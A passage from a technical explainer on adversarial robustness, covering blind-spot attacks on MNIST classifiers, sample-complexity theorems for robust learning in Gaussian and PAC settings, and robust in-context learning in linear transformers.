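The leak is small, but about 640 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels belong to the background, and the attacker can choose which of them leak. The filter removed all such signals during training, so the later layers were not trained to handle them.

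If this account is right, the attack's success should depend on how far the attacker can push the background past the range seen in training. This excess is b + limit − ε. For α = 0.8, β = 0 and the stricter limit of 0.24, it is 0.10 + 0.24 − 0.30 = 0.04. The next table sorts all 13 success rates for the MNIST model by excess. Zhang and colleagues did not do this analysis, which is arithmetic on their published results.

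| Excess | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70% |
| 0.02 | 15.20% |
| 0.04 | 52.30% |
| 0.05 | 75.20% |
| 0.06 | 82.45% |
| 0.07 | 82.50% |
| 0.10 | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.14 | 95.45% |
| 0.15 | 98.60% |
| 0.20 | 99.55% |
| 0.21 | 99.95% |
| 0.30 | 99.95% |

The success rates rise in exactly the same order as the excess. Some of this agreement is expected, since a bigger alteration and a bigger limit should both help the attacker. But the order also holds when one setting has the bigger alteration and the other has the bigger limit. A background of 0.05 with a limit of 0.30 gave a success rate of 75.2%, while a lighter background of 0.10 with a limit of 0.24 gave only 52.3%. The two settings with an excess of 0.10 have the same background but different contrast, and their success rates are almost equal, so contrast seems to matter very little once the background is fixed.

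The same calculation puts all nine published rates for Wong and Kolter's MNIST model in the correct order. For the Fashion-MNIST model trained by Mądry's method, it puts only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. These results extend the pattern to more models but do not confirm that threshold filters cause it, because a network without such filters could also fail on unfamiliar background values.

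Other experiments make the explanation based on filters more plausible. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that Mądry's defence did not do much better than rounding each pixel to black or white. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built thresholds at ε and 1 − ε into the first layer of an otherwise ordinary network. On MNIST, this gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1, in line with their theorem about binary data. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread out, it made no significant difference. Thresholds are probably not the whole defence, however. When Mądry and colleagues tried adding the features they had found to a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

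If the background matters, a bright enough one should cause errors without any attack. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tested brightening as one of 15 ways of corrupting MNIST digits. On brightened images, an ordinary network still classified 97.32% correctly, but a network trained by PGD fell to 44.64%, and a second one with a different design fell to 10.36%, about the same as guessing. Both handled blur and mild random noise about as well as the ordinary network. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) repeated the test with other adversarially trained models, including a certified one by Wong and colleagues, and also found severe drops.

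Mu and Gilmer also blame thresholding, and put the threshold at around 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that at least one threshold is lower, since the attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the background could reach only 0.35. Thresholds can't be the only cause of trouble with brightness, because a capsule network, a different design that had no adversarial training, scored 19.67% on the same brightened digits.

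The threshold account may also explain why altering the contrast hardly changed the measured distance. If the features used to measure distance came from the attacked network, its threshold filters would have erased a faint grey background before the network computed any features. The background would affect the features only once the attacker amplified it.

Both explanations can be partly right. MNIST contains no digits on grey paper, so training never penalised a network for placing its threshold too low. The two explanations differ in what they imply for other data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't scale to complex, high-dimensional data, where blind spots are almost inevitable, and they already count about half of the CIFAR-10 test images as being in blind spots. But they do so because attacks on those images succeed. The contrast experiment covers only MNIST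 and Fashion-MNIST, and a flaw that depends on nearly binary pixels is weak evidence about photographs.

Some evidence suggests a related weakness in photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 classifiers significantly less accurate under severe fog and contrast changes. Thresholds are unlikely to be the cause. But the models misclassified the altered photographs without any attack, so the photographs were not blind spots in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

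### Is the total change too large?

A defender can object that the attack is just a roundabout way to use a larger budget. Mądry's model is meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 from the original image. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the first step moves a background pixel from 0 to 0.30, and the second can move it to 0.60, twice the permitted change. The excess calculated above is the amount by which the total change to a background pixel can exceed the budget.

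A comparison between two papers supports the objection. Against Wong and Kolter's MNIST defence, the strongest blind-spot attack alters the background by 0.10 and then perturbs the image by up to another 0.10, so the final image is always within 0.20 of the original. It succeeded on 86.35% of the images. Song and colleagues ran plain PGD against the same defence with a budget of 0.20 and succeeded on 83.5%. The attacks differed, and the two trained networks may have too, but greying the background first seems to help the attacker about as much as doubling the budget.

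Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack lies outside the threat model of adversarial training. They reply that x′ is itself a valid image. A scanner or a dim lamp could produce it, and the model would then never receive the version with a black background. A user with such an image would want the same protection as anyone else. The attacker also adds no more noise to x′ than the defence is claimed to withstand.

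The reply is convincing for someone who deploys a classifier, but it changes the question from robustness on MNIST-like images to robustness on altered ones. MNIST images have black backgrounds, so a model could be robust on nearly all images from the MNIST distribution and still fail on images with grey backgrounds. Song and colleagues similarly describe their attack as exploiting a difference between the training data and the test data. They say that fooling a certified model this way does not break the defence, because the threat model is different.

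### Changing the data and training again

The attack doesn't show whether grey backgrounds are inherently hard to protect or the model just wasn't trained on them. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) ran experiments that bear on this question, although they were studying a different one. They altered a whole dataset while keeping the images recognisable, then trained a new model on the altered images and tested it on altered images too, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of image.

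One of their alterations was the one that Zhang and colleagues use, with β = 0. After training on MNIST digits with α = 0.932, the model resisted PGD on 94.9% of test images, compared with 95.1% for unaltered digits. When the digits were first rounded to pure black and white, the figure was 98.5% even with α = 0.79. So lower contrast and a somewhat grey background do little or no harm when the training images share them. This suggests that the blind spots come from a lack of such images in training, at least for small changes of this kind.

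Other harmless alterations did change robustness, even with retraining. Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of MNIST digits, which replaces sharp boundaries with intermediate greys. Robust accuracy fell step by step from 95.1% to 83.1%, while the clean accuracy of ordinary training stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10 they did the reverse and pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1:

$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

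Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, while p = 16 raises a pixel value of 0.60 to 0.91. At p = 16 the photographs look garish but remain recognisable, and ordinary training still reached 92.9% clean accuracy, down from 95.0%. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4%, close to its clean accuracy of 79.9%. This fits the threshold account well, since L-infinity robustness is easy to achieve when most pixels lie near either end of the scale.

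Ding and colleagues did not settle on a cause. One possible cause was that pixels near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, but letting the attack exceed the valid range barely helped it. Another was that the alterations move the classes further apart, but three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes still gave figures of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

They also give a simple example of why clean accuracy reveals so little here. The images have 784 random pixels, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. One rule labels an image by whether its first pixel exceeds 0.5, and another by whether the average of all its pixels does. A classifier can follow either rule perfectly. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the first label only if that pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20% of the time. But the average of so many random pixels is almost always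 very close to 0.5, so the attacker can change the second label for at least 96.8% of the images.

### Would more varied training remove the blind spots?

Ding and colleagues gave each model one fixed contrast, but a practical defence would have to handle many. For purely black-and-white digits, this looks feasible under the stricter limit. Across all the MNIST settings in the first table, an attacker could raise a background pixel no higher than 0.51 and lower an ink pixel no further than 0.64, so a single threshold at 0.6 would separate them. With the full limit of 0.3, the ranges overlap, because background pixels can reach 0.60 and ink pixels can fall to 0.55, and the network would have to adapt its threshold to each image. These conclusions again come from arithmetic, and no model was trained to test them.

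*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment, on colour photographs. Its attack applies changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in sequence with an L-infinity perturbation. It searches for the most harmful order and, using a version of PGD, the most harmful amount of each change. The blind-spot attack is similar but simpler, because it fixes the contrast and brightness and then searches for the perturbation. Models trained only against L-infinity attacks were fragile under the combined changes. Training on a known kind of alteration helps a good deal, even on complex images. When Hsiung and colleagues trained on the combinations, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was on average 30% to 60% higher than for other adversarial training methods against the colour, lighting and rotation changes, and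 15% to 22% higher against the full set.

Results for certified models are similar. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, studied randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the L2 change that provably can't alter the answer:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

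Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.32. The average radius fell by up to 54% on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness or contrast, or with added fog, frost or snow. Fine-grained noise reduced it much less.

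Sun and colleagues count a wrong answer as a radius of zero, so this fall combines lost accuracy with lost protection, and only the lost protection resembles a blind spot. The distinction can matter a lot when accuracy is low. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024), the average radius fell to 0.07 on coloured digits whose colours had misled the model, but accuracy also fell to 21.01%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, training on more varied images, made by altering both coarse and fine patterns, recovered part of the radius.

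Certificates can also cover changes in colour and brightness. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) randomises the colour, hue or brightness of the input and proves that average accuracy stays above a stated level for any sufficiently small shift of that kind. This protects against the first step of a blind-spot attack, but the model's weakness is in the second step, when a small perturbation is added to the shifted image. A defence against both steps would need to guarantee robustness to small perturbations of every shifted image.

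Zhang and colleagues accept that augmentation, adding altered copies to the training data, may remove some blind spots, but they argue that nobody can list every valid alteration in advance. Mu and Gilmer's results with an ordinary network, without any attack, suggest that augmentation may not help with alterations left out of the training data. Training on brightened digits raised the network's accuracy on brightened digits from 97.32% to 99.33%, while training on 30 other corruptions instead lowered it from 97.32% to 94.99%.

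## Why robustness can need more data: the Gaussian model

More varied training images remove some blind spots, but adversarial training also leaves a gap in robustness between the training images and new images of the same kind. Schmidt and colleagues began with such a gap on CIFAR-10, where their network resisted PGD on almost the whole training set, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. Its clean accuracy was 87%, so it could recognise most new photographs but often failed when they were attacked. On MNIST, the same procedure gave about 90% robust accuracy and a small gap.

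They suspected that CIFAR-10 has enough images for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification. To see whether this is possible in principle, they analysed a problem simple enough to solve on paper.

### The model and the three theorems

In the Gaussian model, an example is a list of d numbers, which play the part of pixels. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the example is

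$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where θ is the centre of the +1 class, −θ is the centre of the other class, and g is a list of independent standard normal random numbers. The learner knows that the data have this form but does not know θ. The length of θ is √d, as it would be if every coordinate were +1 or −1. The noise level σ controls how much the two classes overlap.

The ordinary error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Its robust error is the probability that a new example has at least one permitted change that makes f wrong:

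$$\Pr\big[\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ and }f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

This is the population robust risk from earlier, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results for noise levels up to a constant times d^{1/4}:

- A single labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability.
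- For budgets between ¼d^{−1/4} and ¼, a number of examples of order ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.
- If σ is of order d^{1/4} and the learner has fewer than order ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half.

A classifier that always answers +1 is robust on half of the examples, so a robust error of one half is no better than ignoring the input. The last two results differ only by a factor of log d, so they almost determine how much data robustness needs. For a fixed budget, that amount grows like √d, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

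The algorithm behind the first two results is very simple. It multiplies each training example by its label, so that all of them scatter around θ, and takes the average:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

It then labels a new example +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive, and −1 otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 10,000, each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25 (illustrative values, not taken from any of the papers). One coordinate alone is almost useless because the noise is five times as large as the signal, so its sign points to the right class only 58% of the time. The classifier works by combining all 10,000 coordinates.

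Its score on a new example, counted as positive when the answer is right, has three parts. The signal is w·θ, which is about 10,000 however many examples went into w. The noise in the new example adds a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attacker moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight and so subtracts ε‖w‖₁. The robust error is therefore

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

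where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the formula in a more general form. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary error.

With one training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise of size 5. The L2 norm of w is about √(10,000 × 26) ≈ 510, so the new example's noise has a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. The signal is about 10,000, or 3.92 times as large, which gives an ordinary error of about 0.004%. But the average weight has magnitude 4.07, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700 and the attacker subtracts 10,170. Because this is slightly more than the signal, the robust error is about one half.

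| Training examples | Signal | Noise of a new example | Attacker's gain | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,840 | 7,330 | under 0.00001% | 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | practically 0 | 0.03% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 500 | 2,500 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

These values are typical, but the signal varies a little with the training examples drawn. The robust error is mostly between 45% and 60% after one example, and usually below 0.1% after four. The last row shows that a very robust classifier exists, and that the first classifier fails only because its weights are so inaccurate.

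The same inaccurate weights do little harm without an attacker because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, as in the panda example. The total effect of the noise grows only like √d, while the attacker's gain grows like d.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes, uses a similar split to explain where √d comes from. The errors in the weights have size σ/√n each, so they let the attacker shift the classifier's score by about εdσ/√n. This shift must stay well below the signal d, which requires n to be well above ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, n has to be of order ε²√d. The notes also point out that without an attacker, we can rotate the coordinates until θ lies along a single axis without changing the noise distribution, but with an L-infinity attacker, rotation changes the problem because the budget limits each original coordinate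 separately.

With only 10,000 coordinates, the difference between one example and four is small. If d rises to 100 million and σ to 50, which keeps σ at half of d^{1/4}, one example still gives an ordinary error of about 0.003%, but the averaging classifier needs just over 100 examples to bring its robust error down to one half.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

So far this concerns one crude method, and a cleverer one might extract more from the same data. The lower bound limits how much. Its proof treats θ as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, and asks what anyone could know about it after n examples. The best estimate of θ is the average from before, shrunk towards zero:

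$$m=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,w .$$

Given the training data, a new example from the +1 class is normally distributed around m, and one from the −1 class is distributed around −m with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every example of the first class and add it to every example of the second. Both classes are then centred on zero with the same spread, so the labels can't be recovered from the inputs. Any classifier, regardless of its design or training time, is wrong half of the time on average.

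The true centre θ has coordinates of typical size 1, well above the budget ε, and the attack removes only the part of θ that the training data reveal. The rest still separates the classes, but the learner cannot know its direction. With more data, m gets closer to θ until some coordinates of m exceed ε and this attack is no longer allowed.

The coordinates of m have a standard deviation of √(n/(n+σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore stays within the budget as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which gives the theorem's bound, including its logarithm.

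In the example with 10,000 coordinates, this argument proves nothing, because after one training example the largest coordinate of m is already about 0.76, three times the budget. With 100 million coordinates, it shows that every algorithm given four examples has an expected robust error of at least 48%. The theory does not settle whether a better algorithm could succeed with more than four examples but fewer than the hundred or so that averaging needs.

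The attack shifts every example of a class by the same amount and in the same direction, regardless of the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues draw two conclusions from this. First, adversarial examples can transfer between models, as they often do between neural networks, because all models trained on the same data lack the same information. Second, the bound also covers changes in the data without an attacker. If the centre of each class moves by up to ε per coordinate, a learner with too few examples may fail on ordinary inputs from the moved classes.

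This connects the theory to blind spots only partly. The blind-spot attack also starts by shifting the data slightly, but Zhang and colleagues then perturbed the shifted images, and the theorem does not cover that perturbation.

### Binary data and thresholds

Networks had become quite robust on MNIST, even though the Gaussian result seems to imply that robustness always needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues explained this with a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern θ with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^{−1/4}, one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

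A linear classifier, which is based on a weighted sum, needs about as much data to be robust as before. With fewer than order ε²d / log d examples, its expected robust error stays near one half. This bound has d where the Gaussian bound has √d, but the budgets that matter here are much smaller. When the budget exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on. For budgets of order τ, which is of order d^{−1/4}, the two bounds agree.

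A non-linear step that replaces every positive coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1 before classification removes the need for extra data. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot flip any signs, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example is therefore as accurate under attack as it is on unperturbed inputs.

Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so that each coordinate agrees with the pattern 60% of the time. A classifier trained on one example has an ordinary error of about 0.002%, close to the figure in the Gaussian illustration. Even a linear classifier built from the exact θ has an average score of only 2τd = 2,000, which an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can cancel. With the rounding step, the classifier withstands any budget below 1. Two problems that are equally easy without an attacker can therefore need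 very different amounts of data for robustness.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory's prediction on real images by building thresholds into the first layer of a network, as described earlier. To measure the effect on sample complexity, they trained the MNIST networks on subsets of different sizes. Networks with built-in thresholds needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy, with both ordinary and PGD training. The original network could have learned the same filters, and fixing them only reduces what it can compute. The modified networks must therefore need fewer images because they don't have to learn the thresholds from data.

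The lack of improvement on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the theory but supports it only weakly, because many other tricks would also fail there. The success on MNIST may also come with a weakness that the binary model leaves out, since reliance on thresholds is a likely reason why the blind-spot attack works.

### What the model says about real images

The theorem proves that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, but not that it does on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not hold for real images.

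One is the noise level. The contrast between one example and √d depends on noise so strong that single coordinates are nearly useless. If σ is 0.5 instead of 5 in the worked example, with the same d and ε, one training example gives a robust error of practically zero. Nobody knows which σ would correspond to photographs, and there may be no good answer, since the pixels of a photograph are neither normally distributed nor independent.

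The other is prior knowledge. The lower bound averages over all centres θ, so it rules out algorithms that work for most of them. An algorithm could still do well on the patterns that occur in nature if its design favoured them. Convolutional networks already do this to some extent by treating all parts of an image alike. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more such knowledge could improve robustness.

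The theorems are also of little use for estimating actual dataset sizes. Their main statements contain unspecified constants, and the explicit constants in the appendix are loose. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, the appendix guarantees a robust error of 1% from 400 examples if σ is at most about 0.31, but the exact formula shows that one example is enough in that case. The theory therefore makes only a qualitative prediction, that robust accuracy should keep improving with more data after clean accuracy has levelled off. Experiments with subsets of real datasets can check this.

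The theorem assumes that the learner knows the attacker's perturbation set in advance. More data from the same source brings the learner closer to the best classifier for the set, but the result doesn't suggest that such data would help against attacks outside that set. The theorem also covers only two families of distributions, whereas the distribution-free theory concerns what holds for all distributions.

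### Refinements of the Gaussian model

Averaging is a good method when all coordinates of θ are equally large, but Dan and colleagues showed that it is not optimal in general. The best robust classifier separates the classes using what remains of the class centre after the attacker has moved it as close to zero as the budget allows. With equal, independent noise and an L-infinity budget, this means shrinking each coordinate of θ by ε and ignoring those smaller than ε, because the attacker can reverse which class they indicate.

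The averaging classifier keeps those features, so its robust error can stay above the best possible value no matter how much data it gets. Dan and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 coordinates, a budget of 0.1 and noise of 1. In one version, the first coordinate of the centre is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1 each. By their formula, averaging with unlimited data has a robust error of about 20%, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses the first coordinate alone. Their method estimates the centre and the noise from the data and then applies the correction, and its robust error approaches the optimum.

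They also give an example in which no amount of data makes robustness possible. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If the centre is 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere, the best ordinary error is about one in a billion, and for large d the best robust error is nearly as low. If the centre is 6/√d in every coordinate, the best ordinary error is the same, but the attacker can move both centres to zero, so no classifier does better than random guessing. Low robust accuracy therefore does not by itself show a shortage of data.

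Where robust classification is possible, Dan and colleagues worked out how quickly the error approaches its optimum. The excess shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

up to lower-order terms, where r is the distance between the two class centres after the attacker has moved them together, measured in units of the noise. Ordinary learning follows the same law with the original distance. Robustness therefore leaves the 1/n rate alone and changes the factor in front of it. For an L2 budget and noise of 1, that factor grows by exp(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2). If the centre has length 5, a budget of 0.2 requires about 2.7 times as many examples for the same excess error, and a budget of 2 about 3,000 times as many. Depending on the budget and the distance between the classes, the extra cost can be a constant, a power of d or exponential in d. The √d of Schmidt and colleagues belongs to the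 particular regime they chose.

Robust training can also make a model worse on unattacked data, and more data may not fix this. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares the losses of a robust model and an ordinary one on unattacked test data. The gap it studies is the difference between these losses, not the robust generalisation gap, which involves attacks at test time. The analysis uses a linear loss and gives every coordinate of the centre the same size μ. If ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every added example, because the robust model learns more and more reliably to ignore features that the ordinary model uses. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks to zero. The growth phase can be long when ε is close to μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the paper's bound guarantees growth up to about 6 examples for ε = 0.5 and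 up to about 37 for ε = 0.99.

A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), describes cases in which more data helps robust models, hurts them, or helps, hurts and then helps again. These results are consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which is about errors under attack, but they mean that clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether extra data is improving robustness.

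The extra examples may not need labels. In the Gaussian model, order √d unlabelled examples can make up the difference, according to a theorem in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The method trains a first classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to label the others, and averages the newly labelled examples. In the worked example, a classifier trained on one example mislabels only about 4 in 100,000 new ones, so its labels are nearly as good as real ones. The method depends on the unlabelled examples coming from the same source as the labelled ones and on nobody having attacked them.

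### The same gap for examples in a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in their input, called demonstrations, without changes to their weights. This is called in-context learning. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) studies how many demonstrations such a model needs. It uses linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, on Gaussian tasks that differ by a random rotation. The attack changes only the final input and leaves the demonstrations clean.

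Kumano proved that when d is large, ordinary prediction needs only one demonstration to get within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d demonstrations to get within the same margin. This holds for any fixed number of layers, even with the best possible weights.

The √d arises differently here. The noise per coordinate stays constant, the class centre has a length of order √d, and the attacker's L2 budget is large enough to cancel all but a constant part of that length. A rough estimate of the centre's direction is enough without an attack because the signal is so strong, but under attack so little signal remains that a small error in the direction can cancel it. The loss from that error is about √d/n for n demonstrations, so n has to grow like √d.

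With 10,000 coordinates, noise of 1, a centre of length 100 and an L2 budget of 97, a classifier that knew the centre would have a robust error of 0.13%. Averaging 10 demonstrations gives about 95%, and averaging 100 gives about 0.6%. One demonstration already makes the ordinary error practically zero. (These figures are again an illustration, calculated from the formula above with an L2 budget.)

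The paper's more encouraging result is that a sufficiently deep linear transformer can learn robustness on one set of tasks and apply it to others. After adversarial training on many tasks, its robust error on a new task approaches the best possible as the numbers of training tasks and demonstrations grow. Ordinary training does not achieve this in general, even with unlimited data. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

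These experiments support the claim that robustness transfers between related tasks under a known kind of attack. They do not test the √d law, because they do not measure how many demonstrations a model needs as the number of coordinates grows.

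## When robustness needs no extra data: results that hold for every distribution

The √d gap holds for one family of distributions, chosen to make ordinary learning very easy. Learning theorists more often look for a number of training examples that is enough for every distribution. According to results from 2026, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning by this standard. This doesn't contradict the Gaussian theorems, but explaining why requires a few definitions.

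### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The standard framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner has a class of candidate classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given design, and receives n labelled examples from an unknown distribution. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − γ, its error on new examples is within η of the error of the best classifier in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest n that ensures this for every distribution.

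Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and each classifier in the class labels points +1 from some threshold t upwards and −1 below it. One of these classifiers labels all the data correctly, and the learner puts its own threshold at the smallest positive example. It then errs only between the true threshold and that example. Its error exceeds 1% only if all n examples missed the interval just above the true threshold that holds 1% of the probability, which happens with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. With 459 examples, that is below 1%, however the points are distributed.

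For more complicated classes, the sample complexity depends on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of them, it contains a classifier that produces this labelling. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters:

- Thresholds have V = 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left one of two points +1 and the right one −1.
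- Intervals, which answer +1 inside and −1 outside, have V = 2. They can't label the outer two of three points +1 and the middle one −1.
- Linear classifiers on d coordinates, of the kind used in the Gaussian model, have V = d.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recalls the classical result that upper and lower bounds on the sample complexity are both linear in V. If some classifier in the class makes no errors at all, the sample complexity is of order

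$$\frac{V+\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta}.$$

Without that assumption, η² replaces η. In ordinary learning, a learner can come close to this optimum simply by picking any classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

### How robust risk minimisation can fail

The robust version of this method, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data under attack. It is an idealised form of adversarial training that uses the min-max objective from earlier with a perfect attack, perfect optimisation and a count of errors instead of a smooth loss.

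*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that RERM can fail even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. The smallest case of its construction has three inputs, A, B and C, all labelled +1, with no perturbed versions in common. The class has three classifiers. Classifier h_A outputs −1 at one perturbed version of A and +1 everywhere else, and h_B and h_C do the same for B and C.

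The distribution gives equal weight to two of the three inputs, and the learner doesn't know which two. If they are A and B, then h_C is perfectly robust. Suppose the learner sees a single example, A. This rules out h_A, but the learner has to guess between h_B and h_C. Half the time it picks the one with a hole near the other input in the distribution, which gives a robust error of 50%, so its average robust error is 25%. Ordinary learning would be trivial here, since all three classifiers label the unperturbed inputs correctly.

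The general version has 3m inputs, m holes per classifier and m training examples. For every proper learner, meaning every method that must output a member of the class, there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined these constructions for every m into a single class with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples.

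In the small example, a majority vote solves the problem. At most one of the three classifiers is wrong at any point, so the vote is +1 everywhere. But the vote is not in the class, so a method that outputs it is an improper learner. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their method runs RERM on many small subsets of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which builds a vote one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

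Their bound on the number of examples was of order V·V*/η, up to logarithms. V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is about as large as V for linear classifiers, but for some classes it is 2^{V+1} − 1, or about two million when V = 20. The 2019 result therefore left open whether robustness can require exponentially more data than ordinary learning.

It also left open whether RERM fails for realistic classes, such as neural networks of a particular design. RERM doesn't fail for linear classifiers under norm-bounded attacks. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) that a VC dimension that takes the attacker into account equals the ordinary one in this case, but can be larger or smaller for other classes and attackers. A stronger attacker can also simplify learning. In an extreme case from the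 2019 paper, the attacker can turn any input into any other, so only the two classifiers that give every input the same label can be robust, and a single example is enough to choose between them.

### The 2026 bounds

Robust learning does not need exponentially many examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved in August that order (V + log(1/γ))/η examples are enough for every perturbation set if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof of the same bound. They also obtained the optimal rate without that assumption, which has η² in place of η. Montasser's bound for this case has an extra logarithmic factor. No method can improve on these rates for every perturbation set, because one possible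 set contains no changes, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning.

Both proofs use bagging, which trains the same method on many random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Any single RERM classifier may have a hole near a typical new input, as in the example with A, B and C, but classifiers trained on different samples tend to have their holes in different places. To fool the majority vote, an attacker needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers. Montasser proved that, for a typical new example, any one perturbation fools only a small share of them, of order V/n up to logarithms.

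Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, called binomial bagging, tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each training example, then runs RERM on the examples kept. The exact method runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each of n examples in turn, apply the method to the others, and attack the example left out. They show that at most 60V of these attacks succeed, however large n is. Since the method was not trained on the example left out, that example is equivalent to a new one, so the average robust error is at most 60V/n.

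Let q be the number of failures, and for each one fix a perturbation that fooled the vote. The proof counts errors on these q perturbed inputs across the classifiers trained on all 2ⁿ subsets:

1. Consider one failure. Half of all subsets leave out that example, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at its perturbed version, because the vote was wrong. So at least a quarter of all classifiers are wrong there.
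2. The average classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the perturbed inputs. This is possible only if at least one classifier in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of them.
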